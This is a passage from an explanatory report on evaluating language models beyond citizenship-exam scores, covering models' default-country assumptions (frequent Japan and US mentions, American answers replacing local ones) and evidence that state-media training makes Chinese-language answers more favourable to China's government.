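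### Whether exam scores predict useful answers

None of the studies described here reports a correlation between citizenship-test scores and performance on practical questions like these. The closest evidence comes from *DaKultur*, which compared only three models and found that the one with the highest score on citizenship questions was also ranked first by Danish judges.

Researchers could test this directly by running the same models on British citizenship questions and CitizenQuery-UK, then correlating the scores. This would be fairly easy because both sets of questions are public, but it would require more than 11 models. With 11, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.88. With 40, the range would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.77.

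Strong models tend to do better at everything, as in Danoliterate, so the researchers should also include a general test such as MMLU. They should then check whether, among models with similar general scores, the citizenship score helps predict how well a model answers real users' questions. Until someone has checked this, a ministry should treat a high score as evidence that a model knows civic facts, and test practical questions separately.

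### Which country a model assumes

Even if an exam score did predict accuracy on practical questions, it wouldn't reveal some biases, because exam questions are about a specified country, while users often don't say which country they mean.

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that name no country, such as what traditional dances exist. They translated the questions into 24 languages and asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to answer briefly and choose a place. Another model then identified the places in each answer, and it was right in 98% of the 264 cases checked.

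The models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It also varied by language. The table shows six of the 24 languages, with 10,560 answers per row. An answer could mention several countries.

| Prompt language | Country where the language is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
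|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | counted as an English-speaking country |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 |
| Spanish | 66% | 843 | 588 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 |

Models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text on the web. In English, they named Japan almost as often as all the English-speaking countries together.

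Not counting mentions of the prompt language's own countries, Japan had 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518, followed by India, China and France. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned it less often and one mentioned them equally often. The study's title somewhat overstates Japan's lead, because English prompts can add to Japan's total but not to the United States'. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead shrinks from 39% to 18%, and each country leads in 11 languages.

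The result also depends on how researchers ask the question and count the answers. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) took answers to prompts that named no culture and matched each to the culture it most resembled. The United States was the closest match for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. A model told to pick a place may choose a country known for its distinctive traditions, while an answer to an ordinary prompt reflects the culture the model uses by default.

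#### The effect of later training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested whether the preference comes from pretraining or from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They compared eight open models before and after the later training, in English only, and scored how evenly the answers were spread over countries, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B (2024), and it fell for all the others except Gemma 2 9B. Most of the models named more countries after the later training, but their answers were more heavily concentrated on the United States and Japan.

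The makers of OLMo publish versions from the intermediate stages of training, so the researchers could see when the change happened. Most of it came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The smaller OLMo 2 model fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and was at 0.64 after the rest of its training. The researchers did not examine the example answers, so it is unclear why Japan features so strongly. The comparison is also imperfect. A model without the later training can only continue a sentence, so the team had to reword the questions.

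#### When the assumption makes an answer wrong

A wrong assumption about the law is more serious than a harmless description of a Japanese dance. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested for such assumptions by asking 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, again without naming a country. The questions covered things like emergency numbers, drinking ages and constitutions. In the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, although the American answer is right for the local country in only 26% of cases.

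Much of the excess is harmless. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, for instance by listing the phone codes of Korea, the United States and Japan. But in 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave 17 September 1787, the date for the US Constitution. The same model might well give the correct date in an exam on French institutions, because the exam would specify the country.

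Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that later training increased the American bias. They think this happens because chatbots learn to be helpful by listing several possibilities, and the one they add is usually the United States. The more answers a model listed, the stronger its American bias, with a correlation of 0.95.

An evaluator can test for this by asking some exam questions twice, once with the country's name and once without. If a model answers "What is the emergency number in Denmark?" correctly but gives 911 when someone asks in Danish for the emergency number, it has the knowledge but fails to use it.

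### Political answers in Chinese and English

The language of a question can also change how a model describes a government. Waight, Yang and colleagues present six studies of this effect in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the companion site to their study in *Nature* (May 2026). They attribute the effect to state control of the media, which also lets governments shape the text that models learn from.

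Two of the studies looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. The researchers searched it for five-word sequences from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

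Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers gave these models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary web text.

To test cause and effect, another study continued training Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

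The next two studies tested whether commercial models show the same pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, in a setup meant to hide which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that showed it.

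The last study covered 37 countries that each have a dominant language. In countries where the press is less free, models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English, but the two languages differed little where the press is freest. A newer audit of GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, found the same pattern in 38 countries, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

#### How strong the evidence is

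The experiment shows that training on state media can make a model more favourable to a government, and the phrase test suggests that commercial models were trained on some. Neither shows how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media. Censorship also removes criticism from what ordinary people write in Chinese, which could have a similar effect even if the training data contained no state articles. A model might also adjust its tone to suit a Chinese reader's likely preferences. The comparison between countries is consistent with all three explanations.

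The raters compared the English and Chinese answers with each other, so a "more favourable" answer isn't necessarily less accurate. The English answer could be too harsh, the Chinese one too kind, or both.

Web search might change a chatbot's answers. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an audit of six chatbots in which nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, even though most of the news services in the test were not. A chatbot that uses English pages to answer a question in Chinese could be less favourable to the Chinese government than the same model without search.

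#### Passing the exam in both languages

A model can show this difference and still get every civics question right in both languages. Each invented example below pairs an exam question with an ordinary question on the same subject.

| Exam question | Answer in both languages | Ordinary question | Possible answer in Chinese | Possible answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which body is the highest organ of state power under China's constitution? | The National People's Congress | How much power does the congress have? | It passes laws, amends the constitution and elects the president | It almost always approves what the Communist Party's leaders propose |
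| How long is a presidential term in China? | Five years | Why did China abolish the two-term limit in 2018? | To keep the leadership stable and unified | To let Xi Jinping stay in office |

Supporters and critics of the Chinese government agree on the exam answers, so a model learns the same facts from both. They disagree about what else is worth mentioning, and an open question doesn't specify what to include. If the Chinese text a model learned from rarely mentions how the congress votes, its Chinese answer may leave this out, even though the model would confirm it if asked directly. Its answers in Chinese and another language could therefore differ even if every sentence in both is true.

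Training on state media could even raise the exam score, because official articles constantly repeat the names, dates and formal powers of institutions, which exams test. Weak language skills lower the number of right answers, but this gap between languages can exist when the number of right answers is identical in both.

An evaluator needs open questions in both languages to detect the difference. People who know the country can agree beforehand on a few facts that a good answer to each question should include, some that the government likes to mention and some that it doesn't. Counting how many of each kind appear in the two answers shows what a model leaves out, which a rating of "more favourable" doesn't.
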